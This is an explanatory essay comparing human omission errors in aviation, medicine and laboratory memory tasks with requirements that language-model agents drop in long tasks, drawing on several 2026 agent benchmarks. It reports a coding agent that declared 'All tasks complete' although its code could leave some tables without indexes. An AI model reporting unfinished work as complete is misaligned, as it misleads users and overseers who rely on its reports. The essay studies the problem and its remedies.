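# Human omission errors in procedural work and dropped requirements in language-model agents

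## What omission errors are in human work and in language-model agents

An omission error is a required step that nobody carries out, whereas a commission error is a step that someone carries out wrongly. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people perform and fail at work, have long been interested in omissions because skilled people leave out steps they know well. People who test language models now report what looks like a similar error, called a dropped requirement. The model delivers the result of a long task and reports that it is complete, but something that was requested is missing.

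The crew of Continental Airlines flight 795 made an omission error on March 2, 1994, when they began a takeoff from New York's LaGuardia Airport in snowy weather with the pitot heat off. Pitot tubes feed air pressure to the airspeed indicators, and electric heating keeps ice out of them. Ice or snow blocked the tubes. The captain rejected the takeoff when he saw both pilots' indicators showing about 60 knots, but by then the aircraft was moving at about 143 knots, 5 knots too fast to stop safely. It ran off the end of the runway and came to rest on a dike. Of the 116 people aboard, 30 had minor injuries and none died. *Runway Overrun Following Rejected Takeoff, Continental Airlines Flight 795 McDonnell Douglas MD-82*, the report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), lists as probable causes the crew's failure to follow the checklist procedure for turning on the heat and their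 late reaction to the abnormal airspeed readings.

In the NTSB's full accident report, one colleague calls the captain a perfectionist about checklists, and another calls the first officer methodical with them. Pitot heat was on the before-engine-start checklist. The captain told investigators that he had set the knob, and they found it in a position that turns the heat on. The Board still concluded that the heat had been off during the takeoff roll. The heating worked when investigators tested it, and people had moved knobs and switches while shutting the aircraft down. The Board thought the captain could have been remembering his normal routine rather than what he did that evening. So someone who leaves out a habitual step may sincerely remember doing it.

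The agent case comes from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026). A coding agent had to change a database so that newly created, rebuilt and recovered tables would all have the same indexes (structures that speed up searches). Two tests comparing the indexes passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete." But if a table's primary or foreign key was already composite (made up of several columns), the new code stopped before ensuring that the indexes existed. Some tables could therefore end up without them, and a user who read the report would have had no reason to check for missing indexes.

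### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

Omission and commission describe what an observer can see. The psychologist James Reason wanted names for what had gone wrong in the person, so in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* he sorts errors by intention. An error is a slip or a lapse if the actions did not go as planned, and a mistake if they did but the result was still wrong because the plan was at fault.

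Reason's examples come from medicine. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, a failure in carrying out a sound plan. A nurse who delivers a dose late has had a lapse, a failure of memory. A physician who adjusts a dose with the wrong formula has made a mistake, even if he does the arithmetic carefully. A violation, unlike these errors, is deliberate. *OntoPret* (2025), a formal vocabulary for interpreting human behaviour, gives the procedural shortcut as an example in its summary of Reason's scheme. But Reason notes that failing to comply with a standard operating procedure can be both an error and a violation.

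People can omit a required step without forgetting it, so an omission is not always a lapse. One of Reason's examples is a junior doctor who does not reduce a drug dose for a patient with kidney disease because he doesn't know that such patients need less. His error is a mistake. Another is the technician who rewired a signal box shortly before the Clapham rail disaster. He was following a bad rule, having acquired the habit of bending old wires back instead of removing them. A pilot who skips a checklist item to save time omits it on purpose. Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, therefore classified aviation incidents twice, first as omission or commission and then as slip, lapse or mistake.

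Only one of the two scales transfers easily to agents. Anyone can compare a request with a finished file and see that something is missing. Calling the omission a lapse is harder to justify, because it requires showing that the agent had something like an intention and lost it.

### Four stages at which a step can go missing

Reason writes that four things have to go well for a necessary action to happen at the right time and place. The person must form the intention and schedule it (planning). Since people rarely act on an intention at once, they must remember it until the moment comes (storage). They must then start the action and perform it as planned (execution), and they should check now and then that the sequence is going as intended (monitoring). A step can be omitted because of a failure at any of these stages. Someone may disregard the need for it while planning, or mean to post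 a letter and come home to find it still on the hall table. Someone may also leave out the step while performing the rest, and then fail to notice the omission when checking progress.

Reason lists monitoring alongside planning, storage and execution, but its role is to catch steps that the other three have lost. An omission therefore survives into finished work only when at least one of those three fails and monitoring fails too. Omissions can still be common when each part of the process is quite reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that a step has a 1 percent chance of being lost in each of planning, storage and execution, and that monitoring catches half of the losses. About 1.5 percent of steps then stay missing. In a thirty-step procedure, the chance that at least one step is missing at the end is about 36 percent if the steps fail independently.

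An agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps. It produces an instruction to use a tool, such as opening a file or searching the web, reads the result, and continues from there. The harness is the software around the model that runs the tools, keeps the history and selects the text the model sees. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long agent tasks, stresses the distinction between model and harness because the harness often limits how long a task an agent can complete, and a better one lets the same model get further.

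Context is the text a model can read when it produces its next output. Its size is limited, and a long task can fill it. A harness may then use compaction, which replaces older parts of the history with a summary so the work can continue. If the summary leaves out a requirement and the harness has not kept the original request in context, the model's next output will not reflect that requirement unless the agent rereads it. Chen and colleagues warn that summarising or discarding earlier material carries some risk to correctness.

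| Stage | How a person loses the step | How an agent loses the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Never forms the intention, because the action does not seem necessary | Never extracts the requirement from the request |
| Storage | Forms the intention and loses it before the moment for action | Loses the requirement from its context, for instance through compaction, or overlooks it there |
| Execution | Still has the intention but leaves the act out | Can state the requirement when asked, but does not act on it |
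| Monitoring | Checks progress without noticing the gap | Finishes without noticing that the requirement is missing, and reports the work complete |

Published examples exist for most of the right-hand column. *π-Bench* (2026), a test of personal-assistant agents, includes examples from both ends of the column. Agents often answered the explicit request but left preferences or task-specific requirements unresolved until the user spelled them out. In one case an agent used its text-message and to-do-list tools correctly, but the final record lacked the handover details that the task required. Agent research borrows most openly from psychology when it studies execution. It uses the concept of prospective memory, which means remembering to carry out an intended action at the right later moment without being asked. In *TriggerBench* (2026), leading models recalled information about 98 percent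 of the time when asked, in contexts of up to 100,000 tokens (word fragments), but did clearly worse when they had to act on it unprompted.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for different kinds of users. Among the cases that lost points, only 2.1 percent did so on a requirement that the user had raised and the agent never engaged with. In 59.9 percent, the agent engaged with the user's requirements but missed at least one. Another 17.1 percent lost points only on things the user had never mentioned. The remaining 20.9 percent ended before the final step, more than half of them because the user had asked for a draft or a review. In this test, it seems that agents rarely fail to take in a stated requirement and that most losses occur later. However, the 59.9 percent includes cases where the agent attempted a requirement and got it wrong, which is a commission error.

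The table's weakest distinction is between storage and execution. *TriggerBench* separates them by asking the model about the requirement, but the question is itself a cue, meaning anything that can bring a requirement back to mind or back into play. A model that answers correctly may have been overlooking the requirement a moment earlier. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a classification of agent failures, has separate categories for context misses, not following instructions and stopping too early, so people who study agents at least find the distinctions useful, although assigning a particular failure to one category is harder.

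### How common omissions are

According to Dismukes in *Concurrent Task Management and Prospective Memory*, the NTSB attributed 27 major US airline accidents from 1987 to 2001 at least partly to mistakes by the crew. In five of them, a crew's inadvertent omission of a normal procedural step played a pivotal role. One was the LaGuardia accident. In two others, the crew failed to set the flaps and slats for takeoff; these movable wing surfaces provide extra lift at low speed. In another, the crew did not set the hydraulic pumps to high before landing, and the landing gear would not extend. In the fifth, the crew did not arm the spoilers, panels that help slow a landing aircraft, and this, together with other errors and a wet runway, sent the aircraft off the end of the runway. Dismukes points out that these were very experienced pilots who had performed the same step without difficulty on thousands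 of flights.

Five in 27 is a share of accidents and doesn't measure how often people forget steps. Most omissions do no harm and never appear in accident records, and other things also went wrong in each of the five accidents. Reason makes the broader claim that omission is probably the most common type of human error, because, as explained above, a step can be dropped at so many points. He adds that this prediction turns out to be true, but he supports it mainly with the argument rather than a count.

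Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) counted omissions by agents in *Omni-Workspace*. They built 380 research tasks. In each, the agent gets a written instruction of about 200 words and a folder of 5 to 12 files (video, audio, images and text), and it must produce one or more files that meet stated requirements, using the web where necessary. Eighteen models attempted the tasks in the same harness. A run ended when the agent called a tool named "finish" or had used 50 steps. The best model averaged 65.93 points out of 100. Every model scored better on format than on content (87.56 and 63.53 for the best one), so a file could easily look right but lack part of what the user wanted.

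Wang and colleagues used Qwen3.7-Max to label the errors in 760 runs, which covered two Gemini models on all 380 tasks. They divided the errors into two groups. Local execution errors are failures in a single operation, whether misperceiving a recording or image, searching badly, or misusing a tool. Task-state drift means losing track of requirements, evidence or progress across steps. Requirement omission was the most common form of drift, with 272 instances, ahead of lost or misused evidence and redundant tool calls. In a typical case, an agent analyses only one recording when the task was to compare two.

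That comes to about one omission for every three runs, but the share of runs with an omission may be lower than a third, because a single run can contain several. Omission was not the most common error, since the same analysis found 414 errors of perception, roughly three for every two omissions. Reason's claim about people therefore doesn't carry over to these models, at least on tasks with so much audio and video. The omission count also includes cases where the agent replaced a requirement with something else, which are not omissions in the strict sense. A model assigned the error labels. Wang and colleagues found that three model judges agreed on more than 93 percent of individual checks, but those checks were of the finished files, not the error labels.

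Their attempted remedy, OmniFocus, is an addition to the harness that has the agent keep a list of the requirements and the status of each, and puts the latest list into every request to the model. It also replaces images and recordings that the agent has already inspected with written notes. With OmniFocus, requirement omissions fell from 272 to 191, so 70 percent remained, while perception errors fell only from 414 to 407. Scores rose by about five points for both models, and removing only the list reduced that gain more than removing only the notes. These results are what one would expect if many omissions were a storage problem, with the agent losing track of requirements during long runs. They don't prove it, because drawing up a list also makes the agent go through the request at the start, which could just as well help with planning.

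Newer systems still have similar problems. In *DRAFT-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on professional design work, every scored run in the core set delivered files with the right structure, but an automated judge flagged at least one violated requirement in 13 of 32 test conditions for the Astra system and 5 of 28 for Claude. The judge was a model, not a human expert, and a violated requirement is not necessarily an omitted one. In one task, both systems left out a revision that the client had requested, but they said plainly that they had not made it, explained what was blocking it and asked the client to decide. Neither system had dropped a requirement in the sense used here, because neither claimed that the work was finished.

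### Same outcome, same cause?

In both the cockpit and the database cases, a step was missing and the job was reported as done, but the same thing did not necessarily go wrong. Reason traces absent-minded errors to routine tasks performed largely automatically in familiar surroundings, attention captured by a worry or distraction, and some change in the plan or setting. He calls absent-mindedness "the penalty we pay for being skilled". The LaGuardia pilots had a habit of turning on the heat, and that evening the habit failed. The coding agent was handling a particular request about particular tables, and a path through its code failed. It is also hard to think of anything in a pilot's head that corresponds to a harness replacing part of the history with a summary.

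Omissions by humans and language models may have a common cause, but none of the agent studies above tests this. Reason's general rule is that errors arise when the mental processes behind an action are underspecified, and the mind then falls back on whatever response is frequent and familiar in that setting. Language models similarly produce likely text, but this resemblance is too general to be strong evidence of a common cause. Researchers who borrow the human vocabulary tend to be careful about the comparison. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) describes models' failures to follow formatting instructions while solving another problem as a "functional analog" of human forgetting. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) uses "cognitive errors" as a category for analysing incidents, without implying a human-like mental state.

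Whether human omissions and agents' dropped requirements have the same causes matters in practice, because a remedy has to address the cause. A pilot who still intends to turn on the heat may need only a reminder at the right moment. An agent whose summary no longer contains the requirement needs to be given it again in full, and a reminder to "check everything" may not help. Decades of research on human omissions can guide the design of better agents if the causes are the same, but if only the outcomes are the same, that research provides hypotheses that each need their own experiment on agents.

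## Remembering to act later: prospective memory in people and models

Research on prospective memory comes closest to a shared experiment on people and models. Bayen, Rummel and colleagues, in *Prospective Memory*, give the example of someone who wants to buy bread while cycling home from work. If she rides past the bakery, she hasn't forgotten the bread in the ordinary sense, because she would have mentioned it at once had anyone asked what she needed. Answering that question takes retrospective memory, which means recalling stored content when asked, but nobody asks her at the bakery.

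### Einstein and McDaniel's laboratory task

Einstein and McDaniel (1990), in *Normal Aging and Prospective Memory*, recreated this situation in the laboratory. As Maylor (2002) describes the task, participants saw lists of words and had to recall them. The experimenters had told them some time earlier to press a key whenever a particular word appeared. Recalling the lists is the "ongoing task". It keeps people too busy to rehearse the instruction, and nobody reminds them of it, so they have to remember it themselves when the target word appears. The usual score is the proportion of targets for which a participant presses the key.

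Einstein and McDaniel expected older people to do much worse than younger ones at remembering to press the key, but the older group did worse only on ordinary memory tests. Scores on the two kinds of test were also not reliably related. Later studies reviewed by Bayen and colleagues support treating the two as related but distinct abilities. According to *Dual pathways to prospective remembering* (McDaniel, Umanath and colleagues, 2015), the tasks differ in whether people are prompted to search their memory. A recall test includes that instruction, but in the key-pressing task people have to think of searching on their own.

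An intention to press a key when a certain word appears is event-based, while an intention to act at a certain time or after a certain interval is time-based. In *Aging and Prospective Memory*, Einstein, McDaniel and colleagues asked people to do something every ten minutes in one experiment and whenever a particular word appeared in another. Nothing signals that ten minutes have passed, so people have to remember to check a clock. People usually do worse with time-based intentions, although *Poorer event-based compared to time-based prospective memory* (2026) found the reverse in a computerised version of household chores. Most of what users ask of agents is event-based, for example "if you change the interface, update the documentation".

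Someone can also miss a target for an ordinary reason, by failing to recognise the word. Smith and Bayen built a model to separate this from forgetting that there was anything to do. Let P be the probability that someone remembers there is an extra task, M the probability that she recognises the target, and g the probability that she guesses "target" when she doesn't recognise it. Then:

probability of pressing the key = P × [M + (1 − M) × g]

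Suppose she recognises 98 percent of targets but presses the key at only 40 percent of them. P must then be about 0.4, however she guesses, so nearly all her misses come from forgetting that she had something to do.

### Watching for the cue, or being reminded by it

Rebekah Smith argues that for an intention to come to mind without anyone asking for it, people must already be watching for the cue when it appears. They may be barely aware of watching, but it takes some of their limited attention. If she is right, people should do the ongoing task more slowly or less accurately whenever they have an intention pending, even when no cue is present.

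Smith tested this by giving people six target words to watch for while they decided whether strings of letters were real words. They decided more slowly than people who had no targets to watch for, and those who slowed down more also caught more targets. Cohen (2008), in *Number of cues influences the cost of remembering to remember*, notes that Smith found this slowing on trials without a target, and that Smith and her colleagues found it even when the targets were very noticeable.

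McDaniel and Einstein agree that people sometimes watch for the cue, but they think that seeing the cue is often enough to bring the intention to mind. Once someone has linked the word "rake" to pressing a key, reading "rake" can remind her to press it. This should work best when the cue is "focal", meaning that the ongoing task already directs attention to the feature that defines it. The word "rake" is focal for someone deciding whether strings are words, because she has to read it anyway. "Any word beginning with r" is non-focal, because the task gives her no reason to look at first letters. McDaniel and Einstein therefore predict little or no loss of performance on the ongoing task with focal cues, and a loss like the one Smith describes with non-focal cues.

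To test this, experimenters need people who have an intention but aren't watching for the cue. In one experiment described by McDaniel and colleagues, the target appeared only once, after more than 500 trials, when people had largely stopped watching for it. They did well if the target was focal and very badly if it was not. Scullin, Einstein and McDaniel told people that their intention was either finished or suspended, then showed them the old target words in a different task. People responded more slowly to those words than to matched words if the intention was suspended, but not if it was finished. In a later study, experimenters stopped people at various points and asked what they were thinking about. None of the 82 participants mentioned the suspended intention before the first target appeared, but about 40 percent did when stopped just after it. So cues can bring an intention back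 to mind on their own, though in that study they did so less than half the time.

The two sides have since moved closer. Smith now thinks that people begin watching for a cue only when they reach a setting where it is likely. In one of her experiments, people looked at photographs of their campus and had to remember to get money at a particular cash machine. When the photographs followed the order of a real walk, people slowed down most as they approached the machine. McDaniel and Einstein now accept that retrieval from a focal cue is not fully automatic. *The effect of stress on prospective memory in robotic command and control* describes an experiment in which a very demanding second task disrupted such retrieval but a moderately demanding one did not.

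Heathcote, Loft and Remington argue that people with a pending intention respond more slowly because they wait for more evidence before they answer, which gives them time to notice a target. Their attention need not be divided. Statistical models of response times support this account, showing that people require more evidence but gather it just as fast. But Anderson, Rummel and McDaniel found that telling people to respond more cautiously did not help them remember the intention. Bayen and colleagues regard the debate as unsettled. The dispute is a problem for both older theories, because much of the evidence for each consists of slower responses.

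### What pilots forget

Dismukes, in *Prospective Memory in Aviation and Everyday Settings*, suspects that pilots rely heavily on cues to bring habitual steps to mind, because consciously watching for every step would overwhelm them at busy times. He describes a very experienced airline captain who landed his private airplane with the wheels up. The captain usually lowered them when the runway passed under his wing. This time he flew straight in, so that cue never came and he didn't think of the wheels.

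In *Human Memory and Cockpit Operations*, Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes looked for prospective memory failures in the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and others voluntarily report incidents. They read 1,299 reports, a random fifth of those about airline operations in 2001. Memory errors appeared in 105 reports, 75 of which involved errors by pilots. Only one of the 75 was retrospective, in which a crew recalled another crew's clearance instead of its own. The researchers sorted the other 74 by what seemed to be the main cause.

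| Main cause | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or inadequate cues | 27 | The controller told the crew to contact the tower later in the approach, and they landed without calling it |
| Forgetting to monitor | 19 | The crew climbed through their assigned altitude while dealing with a failed instrument |
| Habit | 14 | The crew continued on their usual route after acknowledging a change |
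| Poorly formed intention | 14 | The crew changed runways but left the heading set for the original one |

Thirteen of the reports concerned landings without clearance, and in all but one the crew had forgotten to switch to the tower's radio frequency. Controllers normally tell crews to switch immediately, so the instruction is an excellent cue. In the reports that Nowinski and colleagues quote, the controller told the crew to switch later. The crew heard the cue before they could act on it, and were busy with the approach when the time came. Most of these crews discovered the error just after landing, when they went to switch to ground control as usual and found the radio still on the approach frequency.

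The 74 reports do not establish that 99 percent of pilots' memory failures are prospective. Dismukes warns that pilots are more likely to report errors that could get them into trouble, because reporting an incident gives them immunity from prosecution for their own errors. They are therefore more likely to report forgetting to call the tower than forgetting a frequency and looking it up on a chart. He concludes only that prospective failures are more frequent, more consequential or more memorable than retrospective ones.

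The number also depends on how prospective memory is defined. Dismukes includes habitual steps, such as lowering the landing gear, for what he calls largely practical reasons, even though a pilot doesn't arrive at work having decided to do them that day. Kvavilashvili and Ellis would exclude cases in which someone performs a habitual action in place of the intended one. Removing the whole habit category would still leave 60 prospective failures and one retrospective failure. The study gives good reason to think that the memory errors airline pilots report rarely involve forgetting what to do or how to do it, but it doesn't measure how often either kind of failure occurs.

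People may depend on luck more than they realise to remember what they intend to do. In a small diary study that Dismukes also reports, eight people trained in psychology recorded things they had intended to do. In 22 cases they had chosen a specific cue in advance, and they came across it in 14 and remembered the intention in eight. About half of all the intentions they remembered in time came back when they noticed something they hadn't chosen as a cue.

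### Formatting rules and a second task

In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, published in March 2026, Avni Mittal adapted the laboratory task for language models. She used 90 requests, most of them for short pieces of writing, each with a formatting rule that a program could check, such as avoiding commas or ending with an exact phrase. There were 15 types of rule, with six requests for each. Three models (o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B) followed the rule in 86 to 89 percent of cases when the request included no other task. Mittal then added a second task to each request: a trivia question, a multiple-choice question, one or more arithmetic problems, or a news article to summarise. The rule stayed in the context throughout, so something like compaction could not have removed it.

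Compliance fell for every model, whichever task was added. Mittal summarises the fall as 2 to 21 points, although her detailed results run from 1.1 points (Llama with a trivia question) to 19.5 (o4-mini with five arithmetic problems). Adding more arithmetic problems didn't always lower compliance further. DeepSeek followed the rule 78.5 percent of the time with one problem, 84.4 percent with three and 72.2 percent with five. Some of this variation may be noise, since the 95 percent confidence interval for o4-mini with five problems runs from 54 to 80 percent.

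The type of rule seems to matter a lot. When Mittal added one arithmetic problem, compliance with rules about how to end the response fell by 50 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 17 for each of the other two models. A ban on certain words caused no extra failures in any of them, and a ban on commas caused some only in DeepSeek. Mittal's explanation is that a model can apply a ban on commas at every word, but can follow a rule about the ending only after writing hundreds of words about something else. People also tend to leave out steps at the end of a procedure, but Mittal tested only six requests per type, so a fall of 50 points amounts to three requests. When Mittal later gave the models several rules at once, DeepSeek always added a required postscript and Llama nearly always did. The hardest rules for these two models mostly involved producing a set number of items, while bans remained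 easy.

Some of the failures may not be forgetting. Mittal took a request for a rap song that finished with "Peace!" and no words after it, and added an article to summarise. The o4-mini model ended the song with "Peace!" and then wrote the summary, which the program counted as a failure. A person could easily have understood the request the same way. Mittal examined 187 failures by hand, and in 44 of them the required ending was in the middle of the response, as it was here. Other failures were clearer. For example, DeepSeek was told to use no commas in its response, and it rewrote a sentence without any but then put two in its arithmetic.

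Mittal also tested prompts that stated the rule at the top, under a heading marking it as important, and ended with a reminder to follow all the formatting instructions. Compliance rose to between 90 and 100 percent. However, these prompts left out the original writing task. With one arithmetic problem, the average response was 317 tokens instead of 624. The models therefore had less to do, and usually only one piece of text the rule could apply to. This may be why they often did better with the reminder and an added task than on the original request alone.

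A separate experiment kept the task the same and varied only the closing reminder. The reminder raised compliance by an average of 5.8 points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek, though compliance fell under some conditions. The experiment used only ten prompts per condition. Most prompts also contained several rules, so a reminder might help more when there is only one. Still, this is the fairer test, and it suggests that much of the apparent recovery came from the lighter task.

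Mittal also tested whether having to follow a formatting rule made models worse at the ongoing task. On single arithmetic problems, o4-mini's accuracy fell from 93.3 to 85.9 percent when it also had a rule to follow. The other two models also lost accuracy on single problems, whereas accuracy on trivia questions hardly changed. Mittal's most striking figure, a drop from 93 to 27 percent for o4-mini, compares one arithmetic problem without a rule to three problems with a rule.

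These smaller falls differ from the slowdown Smith measured, which occurred on trials where participants' only extra task was to stay ready. A model with a word limit has to keep to it while working out the answer, and the limit itself could make that harder. The results are also weak evidence about current systems, since all three models were well behind the leading ones by late 2026.

### TriggerBench: the same dialogue with and without a question

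A formatting rule applies to the model's next response. *TriggerBench*, published in June 2026, is closer to the example of the cyclist and the bakery, because something the user said earlier becomes important later. In one case, a user mentions that a cello is in the trunk of the taxi, and the conversation then turns to other things. When the user arrives and gets ready to leave the taxi, the model succeeds if it mentions the cello.

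Tianhua Zhang and colleagues made 1,265 tasks from 488 such situations, which involve belongings, appointments, users' own rules (such as a spending limit), interrupted work, and temporary shortcuts in code. They removed situations in which a model could guess the right reminder from the final message alone, and those in which a strong model failed even when it saw only the two relevant messages. For 440 situations they added a matching recall question, such as "Where did you put the laptop charger?", to the same dialogue, so any difference between the reminder and recall results must come from whether someone asks.

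GPT-4o's recall stayed at 98 percent, but its rate of unprompted reminders fell from over 90 percent, when it saw little more than the relevant messages, to under 40 percent at 100,000 tokens. The rate for a Qwen model that reasons before answering fell from 96 to 44 percent. If Smith and Bayen's formula applies to models, GPT-4o at 100,000 tokens is like the person in the example above, who recognises 98 percent of targets and acts on 40 percent.

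GPT-4o remained much more reliable when users broke their own rules, and still gave about 90 percent of those reminders at 100,000 tokens. The final message in these cases usually repeats words from the rule, whereas in more than 94 percent of cases involving belongings, appointments and interrupted work, the earlier and final messages share no content words. The repeated words resemble McDaniel and Einstein's focal cue, which works because people process it in the same way when they form the intention and when they meet it again. This is only a resemblance, though, because shared words would also help a search engine or any other system that finds related text by similarity, even if it has no intentions.

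Models, like people, did worse when they had another task to do. In one version of the test, the final message also contained an unrelated request, such as for a restaurant recommendation. In dialogues of about 2,500 tokens, this lowered GPT-4o's reminder rate from 63 to 22 percent, but GPT-5.2's, at its highest reasoning setting, only from 98 to 92 percent. In another experiment, the Qwen model had to solve a competition mathematics problem before the final message. It gave about 76 percent of reminders after problems that took it roughly 3,000 tokens of reasoning, but about 40 percent after those that took 50,000.

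The researchers interpret this as a sign of how much reasoning capacity the model has left. They note that among attempts of 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, the model gave 47 percent of reminders after solving the problem and 38 percent after failing. But that range is wide, so if the failed attempts tended to be longer, length could explain part of the difference.

GPT-5.2's 98 percent is less impressive because the model also gives many reminders when none is due. *TriggerBench* tests for this with negative controls, such as a case in which the taxi driver has already reminded the user about the cello. GPT-5.2 correctly gave no reminder in only 44 percent of these controls, compared with 83 percent for GPT-4o. A model that reminds people of almost everything will seldom miss a reminder that is due, but it hasn't learned to recognise the right moment. People make a similar error. McDaniel and colleagues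 cite studies in which participants responded to a target after the experimenters had told them that the task was over.

Changing the instructions mostly reduced one kind of error but increased the other. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be "hyper-vigilant" on a sample of 260 tasks, it gave 88 percent of due reminders instead of 60, but its false alarm rate rose from 12 to 47 percent. Warning GPT-5.2 against false alarms reduced them from 58 to 45 percent. It still gave 95 percent of due reminders when the final message contained nothing else, but when the user also asked for something unrelated, the warning lowered that share from 92 to 57 percent.

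A more basic objection is that many of these failures may not be failures of memory, because the user never asks for a reminder. A passenger who hears about the cello and says nothing at the end of the ride may never have formed an intention to mention it. The researchers tested this with GPT-4.1 by having the user ask for a reminder without hinting at when it would be needed. Reminders about belongings rose from 57 to 100 percent in the short dialogues. In Reason's terms, many of the original failures with belongings therefore look like failures of planning, in which the model had not treated the remark as something to act on.

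The cases with an explicit request are closer to a dropped requirement, and longer dialogues still led to more missed reminders. GPT-4.1 gave 100 percent of the requested reminders about belongings in the short dialogues and 81 percent at 40,000 tokens. For appointments, the rate fell from 81 to 58 percent. Length had little effect on requests about users' own rules. Even in these cases, the models only had to say something in a conversation, without using tools, producing files or claiming that any work was finished.

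### A shared pattern with an open cause

People and models can both fail to act on something that they could report if asked. The evidence for this is more direct for models. Nowinski and colleagues suspect that the crew who stayed on their usual route would have described the new one correctly, but nobody asked them. *TriggerBench* put the question to the model in the same dialogue, and the model nearly always answered correctly.

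Some agent designers already treat keeping an intention and acting on it as separate problems. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system in which one part preserves unfinished intentions and another decides when to act on them. *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (2026) uses ordinary code to keep a record of each intention outside the model. This design was tested on *PM-Bench* (2026), an adaptation for agents of a psychological test of everyday intentions.

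Neither Mittal's experiments nor *TriggerBench* can show why a model fails to act. When GPT-4o doesn't mention the cello, it may never have treated the cello as something to remember. It may have done so but failed to connect the cello with the user's arrival. Or it may have made the connection but answered the user's latest message instead, as the more appropriate response. The output looks the same in all three cases. Mittal suggests that a demanding task crowds the formatting rule out of the model's internal processing, but she did not examine that processing.

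Smith's dispute with McDaniel and Einstein suggests an experiment with language models. When the final message contained another request, GPT-5.2 gave 65 percent of reminders without reasoning and 92 percent at its highest reasoning setting. Perhaps it uses some of the extra reasoning to check the conversation for unfinished tasks, which would resemble watching for a cue. If so, a pending intention should make the model reason for longer even on turns when there is nothing to do, just as Smith's participants slowed down on trials without a target. Researchers could test this by running the same dialogue with and without the earlier remark that sets up the reminder, and comparing how long the model reasons before the reminder is due.

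## Which steps are most often left out

People who leave out a step often can't say why, and researchers can rarely work it out for them. Reason (2002), in *Combating omission errors through task analysis and good reminders*, suggested studying the steps instead. Some steps are often left out, whoever does the job, and they have features that an analyst can look for before anyone forgets them. If the same features matter for models, analysts could also list the requirements an agent is likely to drop without knowing what goes on inside the model.

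### Six features that put a step at risk

*Project Pathogens* (Love, Edwards and colleagues, 2009), a study of omissions in Australian construction and engineering projects, lists six such features, most of them from Reason's work. Reason's own example of a step people forget is taking the last original out of a photocopier. The right-hand column shows how that step scores on each feature.

| Feature of the step | Why people leave it out | Does the last original have it? |
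|---|---|---|
| Heavy information load | The step demands a lot of short-term memory, and part of it gets lost | No. The person only has to pick up a sheet of paper |
| Isolation | The action before it doesn't lead naturally to it | Yes. Each earlier original had to come out to make room for the next, but no page follows the last one |
| Repetition | When a task needs two similar steps, people tend to neglect the second | Partly. The person has already taken out several originals |
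| Concealment | The thing to act on is out of sight | Yes. It is under the lid |
| Position near the end | People are already thinking about their next task | Yes |
| Departure from routine | The usual action takes the place of the intended one | No. Taking out the original is normal procedure |

Removing the last original clearly has three of the six features and arguably a fourth. Reason also blames a false signal of completion, since the person came for the copies and the job looks finished when the last one comes out. Love and colleagues say that the effects of the features add up when one step has several of them, and that people repeatedly omit such a step.

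To test the idea, Reason had 95 people rate 15 things that someone could forget while photocopying. According to Tim Albert's summary for the journal that published the paper, leaving the last original in the machine came out as the most common omission, as Reason had predicted from the features.

The result is encouraging but not strong evidence. The 95 people gave ratings, and these may differ from what they actually forgot at a photocopier. They may have rated this omission highly because it is easy to remember, since anyone who leaves an original behind has to go back for it. Many people who used photocopiers in 2002 could have made the same prediction without a theory. Predicting the order of all 15 omissions would be more impressive than predicting the top one.

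*Predicting dispensing errors in community pharmacies* made similar predictions using SHERPA, a method that goes through a task step by step and considers what could go wrong at each one. Omitted checks were the most common type of predicted error (19 errors, or 21.5 percent), followed by omitted actions (15, or 17 percent). One omitted action was failing to enter the quantity of medicine to be supplied when the pharmacy couldn't provide the whole order at once. This step isn't routine, because most orders don't require it. The percentages are shares of the errors that the researchers thought possible, so they don't show how often pharmacists make them.

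It makes sense that checks are the steps most often left out, because the next step usually doesn't need anything a check produces. But people also skip checks on purpose. Love and colleagues describe designers under time pressure who release drawings without reviewing them, and who do so again on the next project if the result seems satisfactory.

### Leaving the card in the machine

A series of experiments has studied steps that people omit near the end of a task. Byrne and Bovair (1997), in *A Working-Memory Model of a Common Procedural Error*, give the example of someone who withdraws cash from a bank machine and walks away without the card. Getting the cash is the main goal, and taking the card is a postcompletion step, one that remains after the main goal has been reached. Other postcompletion errors include leaving the change in a vending machine and driving off without replacing the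 fuel cap.

A step can come late in a task without being a postcompletion step. Entering the amount comes fairly late in a cash withdrawal, but a customer is unlikely to leave without doing it because the machine won't give her any money until she does.

Byrne and Bovair wanted to explain why people who know a procedure often, but not always, make a postcompletion error. They suspected that it depends on how much else a person is holding in working memory, the small amount of information people keep active during a task. *The Effect of Interruptions on Postcompletion and Other Procedural Errors* (Li, Blandford and colleagues, 2008) describes Byrne and Bovair's experiment, in which participants played a computer game where they destroyed enemy ships with a weapon called the Phaser. To fire it, they had to follow a fixed procedure that included switching on a "Tracker". The postcompletion error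 was forgetting to switch the Tracker off, which they had to do after destroying the ship.

In one of two conditions, participants also had to remember letters while they played. Byrne and Bovair measured working-memory capacity too, and divided participants into high- and low-capacity groups. High-capacity participants without the letters left the Tracker on about 15 percent of the time, while low-capacity participants with the letters left it on about 75 percent. That gap reflects both load and capacity, so it doesn't measure the effect of the letters alone. High-capacity participants with the letters and low-capacity participants without them did not differ significantly, as one would expect if the error depends on how much capacity a person has to spare.

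Byrne and Bovair also built a computer model of the task using a theory called CAPS, in which everything a person keeps in mind draws on a limited supply of activation. Until the player destroys the enemy ship, the goal of destroying it helps keep its subgoals active, including switching off the Tracker. That support ends once she destroys the ship. The remaining subgoal can stay active long enough for her to act on it if she has little else in mind, but if she is also trying to remember letters, they compete for the same supply, and the subgoal is likely to become inactive before she does. The model omitted the step under the same conditions as people did.

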